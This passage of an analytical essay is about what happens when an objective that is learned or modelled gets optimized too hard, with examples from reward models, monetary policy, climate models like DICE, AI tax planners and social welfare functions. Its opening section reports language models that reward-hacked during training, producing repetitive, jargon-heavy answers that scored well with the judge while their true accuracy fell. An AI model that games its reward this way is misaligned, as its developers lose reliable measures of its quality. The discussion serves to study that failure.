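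Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in a judge would shift its whole curve up or down, so it could not make one curve fall while the other rises. The stronger judge's errors might have changed during training. But the answers had also become more repetitive and template-like, which supports the idea that the language model had learned to write answers that the training judge scored highly.

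In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's accuracy on 320 test examples fell by 43 percentage points after training on a flawed reward, as 141 answers went from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The answers also grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. On a smaller test set, accuracy fell from 50% at step 15 of 476 to 33% at step 45, so there was no long period of improvement before the decline.

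*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar result for an AI agent whose reward favoured signs of good work, such as well-formatted answers. The share of its answers that exactly matched the correct one fell from 26.8% to 19.9% despite a high training score. Doubling the maximum answer length did not help, and the paper concludes that the reward was at fault.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines for methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

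Studies of this problem mostly report cases where it occurred. They show that ordinary training methods can cause it, but they are weak evidence about how often it happens. Optimizing a learned objective can also succeed, as it did when neural networks found a popular way of sharing money in the investment game.

### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, uses a simple formula to explain how a flawed reward can help at first and do harm later. The learned reward $r$ is a weighted sum of the true quality $q$ and a spurious feature $s$ that the reward model favours by mistake:

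$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$$

The weight $\alpha$, which is unrelated to the one in Gao's curve, measures how well the reward matches true quality. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that depends on its reward, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1:

$$e^{r/\lambda} = e^{\alpha q/\lambda} \times e^{(1-\alpha)s/\lambda}$$

A smaller $\lambda$ means stronger optimization. Halving $\lambda$ squares both factors on the right, so stronger optimization amplifies both the preference for quality and the preference for the spurious feature.

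In Gans's example, $\alpha$ is 0.6 and a model can give three answers:

| Answer | Initial probability | True quality | Spurious feature | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before optimization, the learned reward has a correlation of 0.88 with true quality, so it would pass most tests. Gans calculates the average quality without optimization and at the limit of very strong optimization. Applying the same formula to the values in between gives:

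| $\lambda$ | Probability of C | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.82 |
| 0.04 | 6% | 0.617 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.55 |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.40 |

Weak optimization mostly shifts probability from B to A, which is an improvement, but strong optimization shifts it from A to C. C's lower quality reduces its reward by 0.30 relative to A, while the spurious feature adds 0.32. The net advantage of 0.02 multiplies the odds of C relative to A by only 1.2 when $\lambda$ is 0.1, but by 55 when $\lambda$ is 0.005.

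This outcome occurs only if the flaw is large enough to give the wrong answer the highest reward. If C had a spurious feature of 0.9 instead of 1.0, its reward would be 0.60, and very strong optimization would select A. Gans also proves that if the learned reward equals the true quality, optimization of any strength helps or does no harm.

### Shared errors, short lists and better models

Errors that affect every policy equally cancel when policies are compared, and partly shared errors do less harm than independent errors of the same size. If three-quarters of the error variance in the first example were common to all 100 policies, the chosen policy would be worth 2.2 instead of 1.8, close to the maximum of 2.5.

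How much this helps depends on what causes the errors. The cost floors in climate models made only some technologies look too expensive, and the first Swedish epidemic model exaggerated the benefits of strict measures. Those errors differed between the policies a government would want to compare.

Short lists limit the damage too, especially if the options differ a lot. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. If neighbouring options are one standard deviation of the error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the analyst finds the best option 73% of the time. If they are three apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. The original paper had understated the disappointment in the first case, putting it at 0.22.

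When errors are normally distributed, adding options makes the curse worse only slowly. If all the options are equally good, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations with three options and about 2 with thirty, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. With a million options, it is still below 5. The example with gaps shows that rare large errors can make long lists of options far more dangerous than this.

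A short list also protects a government only if nobody used the model to draw it up. If an optimizer picked three options from a million, they are subject to the selection effects of searching all million. Searches can easily get that large, since even 20 students can be paired in about 655 million ways.

Better models reduce the problem, but the improvement can be slow. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more data led to higher true rewards. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the achievable gain:

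$$\text{gain} \lesssim \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ is the amount of optimization, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data, and $p$ is the share relevant to a given question. When data are the constraint, doubling this limit requires raising $pM$ to the fourth power, for example from a thousand relevant comparisons to a trillion. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak reward followed the predicted curve closely, though in some experiments a plain logarithm fitted almost as well.

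Higher accuracy on test data also does not guarantee better results from optimization. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes reward models that reason before scoring. They were consistently more accurate than simpler models in validation tests, but this advantage shrank and often reversed when researchers optimized against them.

The example with unfamiliar policies suggests one possible reason. Suppose modellers eliminated every error for the 90 familiar policies and left the other ten as they were. The optimizer's choice would still be worth only about 0.4. This is slightly less than before, because overestimates would no longer place some familiar policies above the unfamiliar ones. To solve the problem, modellers would have to get better data on the unfamiliar policies or leave them out.

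### Can anyone locate the breaking point in advance?

Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can know in advance when further optimization will start to do harm. Calculating that point requires knowing how large the errors become at the extremes, which requires having the true goal in mathematical form. But developers use a learned objective because they cannot write down the true one. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimization.

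This is too strong as a general claim. Gao and colleagues fitted their best-of-$n$ curve to searches of up to 1,000 answers and used it to predict the results for up to 60,000, which the later experiment confirmed. Aouad and colleagues offer a rule for setting the amount of optimization, $K$, which should grow in line with $\log(pM)$. However, both teams had a gold model that supplied the true reward whenever they needed it. Yang and colleagues likewise found the peak by using a stronger judge every 20 steps. Training had already passed the peak by then, but a developer who has saved an earlier version of a language model can go back to it.

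A government can't go back so easily, and a few trials might not reveal the danger. In the example with gaps, a trial search of 100 policies finds nothing wrong nine times out of ten, but a search of 1,000 will probably end in disaster. The curve may not have a familiar shape, either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true reward can improve steadily, rise and then fall, decline immediately, or decline and then recover.

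Maier and colleagues also consider severe harm a plausible default under continued optimization. Not knowing how large the errors become is not enough to support this view, because they may never become large enough to do harm. With independent normal errors, for example, there is no breaking point. They further argue that an objective for a complex goal leaves many things out, and the error can grow through any of them. This is a reasonable concern about a welfare function for a whole society, which is bound to omit something that competes with what it measures.

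The claim is therefore more convincing for national policy than for the AI training that Maier and colleagues had in mind. But a government may not need to know the exact breaking point. In the example with unfamiliar policies, it could have avoided most of the loss just by knowing which ten policies were unlike anything in the data.

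## What happened when policy models were optimized

By the 1970s, economists were using computers to find the best policy in macroeconomic models, some of which had two or three hundred equations. They borrowed a method called optimal control from engineers, who use it to steer machines. The planner writes down a loss function, which adds up penalties for missing targets such as low inflation and low unemployment. A computer finds the path of interest rates, taxes or spending that gives the smallest total loss in the model.

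The British government appointed a Committee on Policy Optimisation, chaired by R. J. Ball of the London Business School, to advise on the "feasibility and value" of using optimal control in the Treasury (Hansard, *Committee on Policy Optimisation*). The committee reported in 1978. Hansard's *Policy Optimisation* records that the minister Robert Sheldon promised in response three new economists to work mainly on research, more academic consultants, and an independent chairman for the Treasury's academic panel. These steps concerned research and advice, and ministers still made the decisions.

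*Optimal control of stochastic non linear models*, a Bank of England paper written almost ten years later, warns of one technical difficulty: in a nonlinear model, the best plan for a world without shocks may differ substantially from the best plan for a world with them. For example, a government that plans to borrow exactly up to a legal limit will break the limit whenever a shock increases its borrowing.

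### Plans that people anticipate

In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott raised a deeper objection, now known as time inconsistency. One of their examples was a flood plain. Suppose living there is worth 20 million to the families who would move in, floods would do 50 million in damage to their houses, and a dam would cost the government 30 million (the figures are invented). The best plan is to announce that there will never be a dam. Nobody then builds on the plain, and society neither gains nor loses. But once the houses are there, a dam saves more than it costs, so a government that recalculates the best policy will build it. Families who foresee this will move to the plain, and society ends up 10 million worse off.

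Unlike the Lucas critique, this objection applies even if the model is perfect. Each decision is the best one available when the government makes it, and the loss comes from the government's freedom to decide again. Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments should commit to rules. An automated planner that recalculates its policy every year would have the same problem unless somebody stopped it from changing course.

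### Optimal policies tested in other models

Economists later began to test policies by finding the best one in one model and running it in others. Levin, Wieland and Williams (1999), in *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, did this with four models of the US economy, including the one used by the Federal Reserve's staff. They looked for interest rate rules that kept both inflation and output stable. A simple rule tuned in one model came close to the best achievable results in each of the other three. Rules with more variables and parameters could do better in the model they were designed for, but typically performed poorly in the others. However, all four models assumed that people understand the economy and forecast accordingly, so the test could not show how the rules would perform if people don't.

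Orphanides and Williams (2008), in *Learning, Expectations Formation, and the Pitfalls of Optimal Control Monetary Policy*, tested that assumption. They fitted a small model of US inflation and unemployment to data from 1968 to 2004 and used this loss function:

$$L = \mathrm{Var}(\text{inflation}) + 4\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{unemployment gap}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{change in interest rate})$$

The unemployment gap is the difference between unemployment and its natural rate, the level that puts no pressure on inflation. Orphanides and Williams computed the optimal policy for a world in which everybody knows the model. The policy has nine coefficients and sets the interest rate using the last three quarters of inflation, unemployment and the interest rate itself. They then ran the same policy in a world where people do not know the model and instead forecast from past data. These people update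 their forecasting equations every quarter, giving recent data more weight.

For comparison, they tried two rules with only two parameters each, which they had also tuned on the assumption that everybody knows the model. One was a rule from earlier work by Levin, Wieland and Williams:

$$i_t = i_{t-1} + 1.05\,(\pi^e - \pi^*) - 1.39\,(u_{t-1} - u^*)$$

Here $i$ is the interest rate, $\pi^e - \pi^*$ is the gap between forecast inflation and its target, and $u - u^*$ is the unemployment gap. The other rule, which is their own, responds to the change in unemployment instead of its level. The table shows the losses, and lower losses are better.

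| Policy | People know the model | People learn from data |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal control | 6.65 | 13.39 |
| Rule from Levin and colleagues | 6.97 | 9.78 |
| Orphanides and Williams's rule | 7.43 | 10.66 |

The optimal policy's loss was 0.32 lower than the first rule's if the optimal policy's model was right, and 3.61 higher if people were learning. A central bank would have to be about 92% sure that people knew the model before the optimal policy had the lower expected loss. The 3.61 gap shrank to 0.46 when people updated more slowly, giving old data more weight, and grew to about 6 when they updated faster.

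The optimal policy failed because it responded too weakly to inflation. If inflation stays one percentage point above target, everyone expects it to stay there, and unemployment remains at its natural rate, then after four quarters the simple rule has raised the interest rate by 4.2 points and the optimal policy by only about 1 point. In the model used to derive the optimal policy, a mild response is enough because people know that the central bank will bring inflation down, and they set their prices accordingly. But people who learn from data see inflation persist and come to expect more of it. With this kind of learning, the standard deviation of inflation rose from 1.84 to 2.75 points under the optimal policy, but only from 1.88 to 1.99 under the simple rule.

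Orphanides and Williams found that they could partly repair the optimal policy by optimizing a different objective from the one they used to judge the result. They reduced the weight on unemployment from 4 to 1.2 and the weight on interest-rate changes from 1 to 0.2, which gave inflation relatively more weight. The loss, measured with the original weights, fell from 13.39 to 10.23. This was still slightly worse than the first simple rule, and they could find the right weights only because they knew how people in the simulation learned.

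The comparison is somewhat biased towards the simple rules, because Orphanides and Williams picked rules that had already proved robust in other models. They also acknowledge that no set of tests can prove a policy robust, because it may fail in an untested model. But an optimizer had also tuned the simple rules under the same mistaken assumption about expectations, and its two-parameter solutions held up much better than its nine-parameter one.

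Simple rules do not remove the need to get the economy's structure right. *Monetary Policy Under Uncertainty in Micro-Founded Macroeconometric Models* (Levin, Onatski and colleagues, 2005) found that a rule that stabilized only wage inflation did almost as well as the optimal policy and coped with wrong parameters and unexpected kinds of shock. But the optimal policy changed a great deal when wage contracts were modeled differently.

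In *Monetary Policy Mistakes and the Evolution of Inflation Expectations*, Orphanides and Williams (2009) used a simulation of American history to test whether optimal control would have prevented the high inflation of the 1960s and 1970s. They found that it would have, provided the Federal Reserve had excellent information about the structure of the economy. In the published version, they argue that with realistic knowledge the method invites the kind of errors that made inflation unstable in those decades.

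### The warming that DICE calls optimal

DICE, Nordhaus's climate-economy model, searches for the path of emission cuts that maximizes

$$W = \sum_t U(c_t)\,L_t\,R_t$$

where $c_t$ is average consumption per person in year $t$, $U$ converts it into well-being, $L_t$ is the population, and $R_t$ is the weight given to people living in that year. DICE also gives less weight to a dollar if the person who receives it is rich, and it expects people in the future to be richer than people today.

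Together, these two kinds of discounting have a very large effect. *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets* (Hänsel, Drupp and Johansson, 2020) compares Nordhaus's choices with the median answers in a survey of 173 experts. Nordhaus discounts future well-being by 1.5% a year, while the experts' median is 0.5%. If the economy grows by 2% a year, $100 of climate damage a century from now counts as about $1.30 today with Nordhaus's values and about $8.40 with the experts'. In Nordhaus's *Revisiting the social cost of carbon*, switching to the low discounting used in the British government's Stern Review raises the social cost of carbon from $31 to $197 a ton.

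The warming under DICE's optimal policy has changed considerably between versions. In the 2016 version, it reaches 3.5 °C by 2100, according to Hänsel and colleagues. *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test* puts the 2013 version's optimum about 0.2 °C lower. In *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, Barrage and Nordhaus (2024) report an optimum of 2.6 °C for the 2023 version, compared with 3.6 °C under current policies. They had almost doubled the model's estimate of damage from a given amount of warming, partly by adding an allowance, based on judgment, for effects that existing studies leave out. The new version also lets governments cut greenhouse gases that earlier versions had treated as beyond their control.

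Hänsel and colleagues kept the basic structure of the 2016 version and updated its components one after another. Each row of the table includes the changes above it. The last two rows have two figures because there are two ways to combine the experts' views on discounting: taking the median of the 173 resulting climate paths, or running the model once with the median values.

| Change to DICE | Optimal warming by 2100 |
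|---|---|
| None | 3.5 °C |
| Newer climate science | just below 3 °C |
| Higher climate damage | 2.2 °C |
| Experts' discounting | 2.0 or 1.7 °C |
| Deeper cuts in gases other than CO₂ | 1.8 or 1.5 °C |

The effect of each change depends on the order in which the changes are made. Hänsel and colleagues found that the experts' discounting lowered the optimum by 0.2 or 0.5 °C when applied after the other updates, but by 0.4 or 1.0 °C when applied to the original model. With all the updates, about three-quarters of the experts' views led to an optimum consistent with the 2 °C target, and a third led to an optimum consistent with 1.5 °C.

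Damage estimates are uncertain. Hänsel and colleagues assume that 3 °C of warming would cost 6.7% of world output, three times the figure in the 2016 version. Barrage and Nordhaus use 3.1% in their main results and 9% in a test, even though the 9% and the 6.7% come from the same research by Howard and Sterner. They find that the 2 °C target passes a cost-benefit test with 9% damage or with a discount rate of 2%. Wijst, Bosello and Dasgupta also obtain an optimum below 2 °C in *New damage curves and multimodel analysis suggest lower optimal temperature*, using new damage estimates and several models.

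The optimum also depends on the model's structure. In DICE, the cost of cutting emissions in 2050 falls over time regardless of what anyone did before 2050, which favors waiting. *Modeling myths* (Grubb, Wieners and Yang) added a cost for changing course quickly and reduced the permanent cost of low emissions, to represent industries that adapt and technologies that improve with use. In the version with the strongest effect, the best initial spending rose from 0.055% of world output to about 0.3%, and warming stayed below 2.3 °C without any change to DICE's modest damage estimates. (The paper puts the optimum of the unmodified 2016 model at 3 °C, lower than the figure in Hänsel and colleagues.) It is unclear how closely the real energy system resembles that version, but there is strong evidence that using clean technologies makes them cheaper.

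Even when the optimum changes a lot, the regret can be small. Barrage and Nordhaus estimate that, in present value, the world would be $120 trillion richer under their optimal policy than under current policies, and $107 trillion richer under the 2 °C target. The difference is about 0.2% of the total value of future consumption. They explain that the "wealth hill is flat" near its top, so policies some distance from the optimum do almost as well.

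But the hill is flat only near the top, and a different damage function moves the top. Suppose warming would reach 4 °C without any policy, and the total loss from choosing a temperature $T$ is

$$(4-T)^2 + b\,T^2$$

where the first term is the cost of cutting emissions and the second is climate damage (the figures are invented). If $b$ is 1, the best temperature is 2 °C, and if $b$ is 3, it is 1 °C. A government that assumes 1 when the truth is 3 has a regret of 4. One that assumes 3 when the truth is 1 has a regret of only 2, because the hill is less steep when damage is lower. The optimum for DICE's standard damage estimate may therefore be a poor choice if damage is much higher, even though it looks close to its neighbours within the model.

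### Why least-cost scenarios rely on carbon removal

The large process-based models take a climate target as given and find the cheapest way to meet it. Their solutions came to depend heavily on removing carbon dioxide (CO₂) from the air, mainly through bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). In BECCS, plants absorb CO₂ as they grow, a power station burns them, and equipment captures the CO₂ and stores it underground. *A Review of Criticisms of Integrated Assessment Models* (Gambhir, Butnar and colleagues, 2019) reports the criticism that the scenarios included unrealistically large amounts of this largely untested technology. According to Hänsel and colleagues, in the median scenario that limited warming in 2100 to 1.5 °C, the world was removing 12 billion tonnes more CO₂ a year by 2100 than it emitted, roughly a third of what fossil fuels emit each year today.

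The arithmetic of least-cost planning explains much of this. Warming depends mainly on the total CO₂ that people have added to the air, so for a target in 2100, removing a tonne in 2080 can make up for emitting one in 2020. The model also discounts future costs, so at a 5% discount rate, removal that costs $200 a tonne in 2080 has a present cost of only about $11 in 2020. The model will then postpone any emission cut that costs more than that in 2020, as long as it can expand removal later. A planner who doubted that BECCS would work on this scale would cut more emissions early as insurance, but the model assumes BECCS will work, so its plan leaves out those extra cuts.

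Modellers had also guessed the cost and potential of BECCS from very little experience, so it resembled the unfamiliar policies whose scores contain the largest errors. The optimizer would tend to select BECCS if the guess was too optimistic and leave it unused if the guess was too pessimistic. The models also limited solar power too tightly, even though decades of data on it were available.

The choice of target also explains part of the reliance on carbon removal. Gambhir and colleagues point out that the 1.5 °C goal leaves so little room for further emissions that some removal is virtually unavoidable. Some scenarios for strict targets already needed carbon prices of tens or even hundreds of thousands of dollars a tonne. Modellers can fairly reply that the scenarios showed what such a target would require. This is a weaker defence of how much removal the scenarios used, and some modellers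 have since run scenarios that restrict BECCS to see what would replace it.

Barrage and Nordhaus rule out net carbon removal before 2120, and the 1.5 °C target is infeasible in their model. Hänsel and colleagues allow net removal from the middle of this century and let the temperature exceed 1.5 °C temporarily. Whether the target is impossible or optimal in a model can thus depend on what its modellers assume about carbon removal and timing.

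Least-cost planning can produce other unrealistic advice. Gambhir and colleagues note that many models assign poor countries a large share of the emission cuts because they assume clean technologies are cheaper there. In practice, unreliable power markets and scarce equipment may make those cuts more expensive, and the cheapest way to divide the cuts among countries may not be fair.

### The AI Economist

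In *The AI Economist*, a neural network called the planner learns to set income taxes that maximize a measure of social welfare in a small simulated world. A handful of workers collect wood and stone, trade them and build houses. Each worker learns by trial and error to maximize its own well-being, which rises with after-tax income and falls with effort. The planner receives public information such as incomes and sets a tax rate for each income bracket, with the same rates for all workers.

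Training the planner and the workers at the same time is difficult, because the best tax and the best way to work depend on each other. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the researchers first trained the workers under random taxes, and only then began training the planner alongside them.

The standard of comparison was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. For the highest incomes, if an extra dollar for the rich adds nothing to social welfare, it gives a tax rate of

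$$\tau = \frac{1}{1 + a e}$$

where $a$ describes how incomes are distributed at the top and $e$ measures how strongly people reduce their reported income when taxes rise. With $a = 1.5$ and $e = 0.25$, the best rate is 73%. The formula does not follow workers as they learn, trade with one another and change what they do from year to year, so a planner that can observe all this in a simulation might do better.

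The 2020 version of *The AI Economist* reports that, within its simulation, the AI planner's tax schedule scored 16% higher than the Saez formula on equality multiplied by productivity. The schedule performed well even though the simulated workers had learned to avoid tax, for instance by shifting income between tax periods. The 2021 version of the paper reports that the planner also found the theoretical optimum in one-step economies simple enough for theory to give an exact answer. This is good evidence that the search works, but not that the simulated world resembles a real one.

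*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cautions that the ranking of tax schedules depends on the chosen welfare function and on people responding only in ways the simulation allows. The simulated workers could not emigrate, hide income abroad or vote the planner out. If such responses raised $e$ in the Saez formula from 0.25 to 0.5, the best top rate would fall from 73% to 57%, and a planner trained in a simulation without them would set taxes too high.

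### Tests outside the simulator

The 2020 version of *The AI Economist* also tested a learned tax schedule on people recruited online, who played a version of the game for money. The schedule balanced equality and productivity about as well as the Saez formula, so most of the 16% advantage did not carry over to real players. It did score higher than the formula on a welfare measure that gives more weight to people with low incomes. An online game still differs greatly from a national economy, in which people can change careers or move abroad.

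Later tax planners have mostly faced easier tests. The language-model planner in *LLM Economist* scored far above US federal tax rates, but Karten and colleagues tested both schedules on the same kind of simulated workers that the planner had used to design its own. All of those workers ran on a small 2024 language model. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that a language-model planner beat the Saez formula and two other tax systems in an evaluation framework that the paper introduces. The welfare gain that Mi and colleagues reported was also simulated.

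These results show that a planner can find high-scoring policies. They provide little evidence about regret, because an error in the simulated workers would affect both the design and the test. A fairer test could at least use simulated workers built by another team, as macroeconomists did when they ran a rule from one model in three others. Trott and colleagues, who optimized pandemic policy, call their work a proof of concept and say they do not endorse using it in actual policymaking.

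The clearest success with real people is the investment game of Koster and colleagues, in which new players preferred the learned rule to the standard alternatives. No one has tested any of these AI planners' policies on a national economy.

### Where optimization helped

The two successes outside the original model, the interest-rate rules and the investment game, both involved outcomes that people could observe quickly. The interest-rate rule also corrects for errors, whatever their cause, because it keeps raising the interest rate as long as forecast inflation is above target and unemployment is at its natural rate. This does not require an accurate prediction of how much each increase will achieve.

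The interest-rate rules also had few parameters, which left the optimizer little room to exploit the peculiarities of one model. That is probably only part of the explanation, because the policy in DICE is simple too. It is a path of emission cuts for the whole world, and the warming under the optimal path still changed by almost a degree between two versions by the same modeller.

Governments that use DICE have no comparable way to correct its mistakes in time. A central bank learns within a year or two whether inflation is falling, while a government that underestimates climate damage may find out only after decades of emissions, part of which will stay in the air for centuries. Plans that depend on carbon removal have the same weakness, because if the technology falls short in 2080, the emissions it was supposed to offset will already have happened.

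## Whether social welfare can be learned from data

Statistical offices count jobs, exports and deaths, so anyone can eventually check a model that predicts them. Nobody records social welfare, so a model can learn about it only from stand-ins, and each leaves something out. Income misses much of the harm of falling ill. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (Layard and Oparina, 2026) reports that almost 90% of governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, now ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. However, two people may use the same scale differently. People's choices depend on what they know and can afford as well as on what is good for them. A vote counts the same whether the voter cares a great deal or hardly at all.

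### The 2025 US tariffs

In 2025 the United States raised its average tariff from 2.4% to 9.6%, the highest level in eighty years. *Tariffs in 2025* (Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal, 2026) uses data from that year, including almost 1.2 million quarterly changes in imports by product and country of origin. It estimates that the effect on US welfare was between a loss of 0.13% and a gain of 0.10% of GDP.

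The sign depends on the terms of trade, which are the prices of a country's exports relative to its imports. When a tariff makes imports more expensive, Americans buy more domestic goods. This may push up American wages and prices, including the prices that foreigners pay for American exports, so that other countries bear part of the cost. If those prices do not move, the tariff only distorts what Americans buy, and the country loses. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal ran their model both ways (figures in % of GDP):

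| Source of the welfare change | Terms of trade fixed | Terms of trade adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Import prices | −0.85 | −0.88 |
| Domestic prices | −1.69 | −5.01 |
| Wages and profits | +1.37 | +5.16 |
| Tariff revenue | +1.08 | +1.15 |
| Total | −0.13 | +0.10 |

The parts do not add up exactly because they interact. The 0.10% gain remains after much larger gains and losses nearly cancel, and an error of about 2% in the figure for wages and profits would be enough to erase it.

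The data could not show which version was right. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal compared products with higher and lower tariffs and found that foreign sellers absorbed only about 10% of the tariffs. But a general rise in American wages affects all American goods at once, so comparing products does not reveal it. They also found no sign that producer and export prices had risen more in sectors with higher tariffs, but both versions of the model predicted little or no such pattern. The instrumental-variable test of Adão and colleagues rejected neither version when it gave large trade flows more weight, and rejected both when it weighted all flows equally.

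Further data may show how prices respond, but other questions would remain. If workers can move between industries, the range widens to between −0.50% and +0.28%. The model also omits the cost of servicing foreign-owned American assets, which rises if American prices rise. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal put that cost at 0.34% of GDP, more than three times the estimated gain. They add that other events of 2025, such as the boom in artificial intelligence, may be hiding a larger effect in either direction.

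This is a serious problem for anyone who wants labelled examples of good and bad policies. A person can label a photograph of a cat by looking at it, but needs a model to calculate the label for a tariff. Suppose researchers label 500 past tariff increases using the version with fixed terms of trade. In that version every tariff lowers welfare by construction, so all 500 get the label "bad". A neural network trained on 400 of them would classify the other 100 perfectly, but it would have learned only the researchers' assumption.

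The tariffs are a hard case because the gains and losses nearly cancel. Economists have much less doubt that Brexit reduced output. For policies with large effects, labels could often have the right sign even if their size was wrong. But output is only a stand-in for welfare, and so is the real income of a single representative consumer, which Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal use. Real wages in the industries that trade fall by 4.3% in one version of their model and 2.5% in the other. Someone who gives those workers extra weight might call the tariffs harmful even if the total is positive.

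### Judgments that outcome data cannot supply

Suppose a model perfectly predicts how satisfied three people will be with their lives, on a scale from 0 to 10, under each of two policies.

| | Ida | Jon | Kim | Sum | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 1 | 8 | 9 | 18 | 6.83 |
| Policy Y | 5 | 6 | 6 | 17 | 7.14 |

Two reasonable rules rank the policies differently. Policy X scores higher on the sum, and Policy Y scores higher on the sum of square roots, which gives more weight to people who are badly off.

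Even the plain sum assumes that a point means the same for everyone. If each of Kim's points stood for half as much well-being as other people's, the sums would be 13.5 for X and 14 for Y, and Y would win under both rules. Layard and Oparina defend the assumption as roughly right. When researchers ask people the same question again, the answers vary by similar amounts at all points on the scale, which suggests the points are evenly spaced. Life satisfaction also correlates substantially with people's circumstances, which would be unlikely if everyone used the scale in their own way. This is good evidence for comparing averages of large groups, but weaker evidence for weighing one person's gain exactly against another's loss.

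How much more a gain should count for people who are badly off is, in Layard and Oparina's words, "an ethical question, to which there is no scientific answer". What the public thinks about it is a factual question, and they asked 2,068 British adults. If raising somebody's life satisfaction from 2 to 3 is worth 100, how much is it worth to raise somebody else's from 3 to 4, from 4 to 5, and so on? The median answer fell to 50 for the step from 8 to 9. They summarized the answers with a formula in which an extra point for a person at level $U$ has the weight

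$$U^{-\alpha}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0, everyone's points count equally. Larger values give more weight to the least satisfied. The estimate was 0.48, which is close to adding up the square roots of people's points.

The value of $\alpha$ can change which policy ranks higher. Layard and Oparina compare two programmes with the same cost, one that raises 1,000 people from 2 to 3 and one that raises 1,500 people from 8 to 9. With equal weights, the second is better. With the median answers, the first is better, by 100,000 to 75,000. Under the formula, the ranking flips at an $\alpha$ of about 0.29, where $4^{-\alpha}$ equals two-thirds. Respondents who rated their own lives at 9 or 10 had estimated $\alpha$ values of 0.24 and 0.14 respectively, so the second programme would rank higher under their weights.

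The answers also depend on how researchers ask. About a fifth of respondents said the questions made no sense at all, and the estimate from their answers was −0.10, compared with 0.61 among those who said the questions made complete sense. Another team asked 300 British adults to choose between gambles. Their choices implied that if raising someone from 2 to 4 is worth 100, raising someone from 8 to 10 is worth between about 2 and 12, whereas the direct questions implied more than 50. Models trained on each set of answers could both fit their data well but would recommend very different policies.

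Future generations cannot answer surveys or vote, so people alive today have to decide how much weight to give them. In DICE, that choice strongly affects how much warming counts as optimal.

Somebody also has to decide what counts besides income. *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (2026), for example, groups people by background and gives extra weight to groups with poor prospects. Two countries with identical income distributions can then get different scores if poverty is concentrated in one group in the first country and spread evenly across groups in the second. Leaving such a concern out of the objective is also a choice, and optimizing that objective can increase the harm the omission does.

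*Optimal Policy Choices Under Uncertainty* (2025) separates the judgments from the estimates in a formula for the welfare gain from spending a little more on a policy:

$$\text{gain} = \eta \times \mathit{WTP} - \mu \times G$$

$\mathit{WTP}$ is what the recipients are willing to pay for the policy, and $G$ is its net cost to the government. Experiments and tax records can improve estimates of both. The weight $\eta$ is the social value of an extra dollar for the recipients, and $\mu$ is the value of a dollar in the government's budget. Suppose two policies have the same net cost, and one is worth $1 million to poor families while the other is worth $1.5 million to rich families. The first is better only if an extra dollar for the poor has more than one and a half times the social value of an extra dollar for the rich.

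### Arrow's theorem

One might hope to avoid these judgments by asking people to rank the policies and combining their rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of doing this can meet a short list of modest conditions when there are at least three options. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) gives the standard list:

- The method works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
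- If everybody prefers A to B, society ranks A above B.
- Society's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.
- The result is consistent, so if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C.

Majority voting fails the last condition. Suppose Ida ranks three policies A, B, C, Jon ranks them B, C, A, and Kim ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. An automated planner that always switched to whichever policy a majority preferred to the current one would go from A to C to B and back to A endlessly.

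Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, which contain no information about how much people gain or lose. Suppose the three also rate the policies on a common scale:

| | Ida | Jon | Kim | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 8 | 19 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 7 | 23 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 9 | 13 |

The rankings are the same as before, but B now wins on the sum, and also on the product and on the lowest rating. Kim ranks B last but likes it almost as much as the others. As *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) explains, when people's welfare is comparable in this way, a numerical social welfare function can satisfy Arrow-style conditions. With some further assumptions, including equal treatment of everybody, it must belong to the power-mean family, whose exponent $p$ sets how much inequality matters. (Layard and Oparina's $\alpha$ is $1-p$.)

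So richer information removes the impossibility but leaves the choice of $p$ open. It also requires a common scale of welfare, which nobody can observe directly.

### Learning from comparisons

To train a reward model, developers combine comparisons from many people. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews what happens when those people disagree. The usual method fits one reward function for everybody. Given unlimited data and a fully flexible model, it ranks options by their Borda score, the share of comparisons that an option wins against a randomly drawn alternative. Developers who use this method have therefore adopted an eighteenth-century voting rule, perhaps without realizing it.

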